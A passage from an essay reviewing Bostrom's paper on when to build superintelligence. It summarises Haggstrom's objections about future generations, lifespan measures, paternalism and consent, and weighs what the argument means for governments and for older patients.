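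In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom makes a similar complaint about future generations. He also objects that the model measures how long and how well people live, which differs from what most people prefer. He thinks the average person would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, and that few would answer 20% or even 1%. He considers it paternalistic to override such preferences for people's own good.

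Haggstrom also complains that the paper never mentions consent. In the surgery analogy, the patient decides whether to have the operation. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom had replied to a similar point from Kulveit that one can analyse a patient's options without deciding who should make the choice.

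That answer is reasonable for a philosophy paper but less useful to a government, which would have to decide for people who disagree about the risk and have different amounts to lose. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy would. In the Alzheimer's example, however, eight years of trials would leave many of the oldest patients without a treatment even if nobody slowed general AI.
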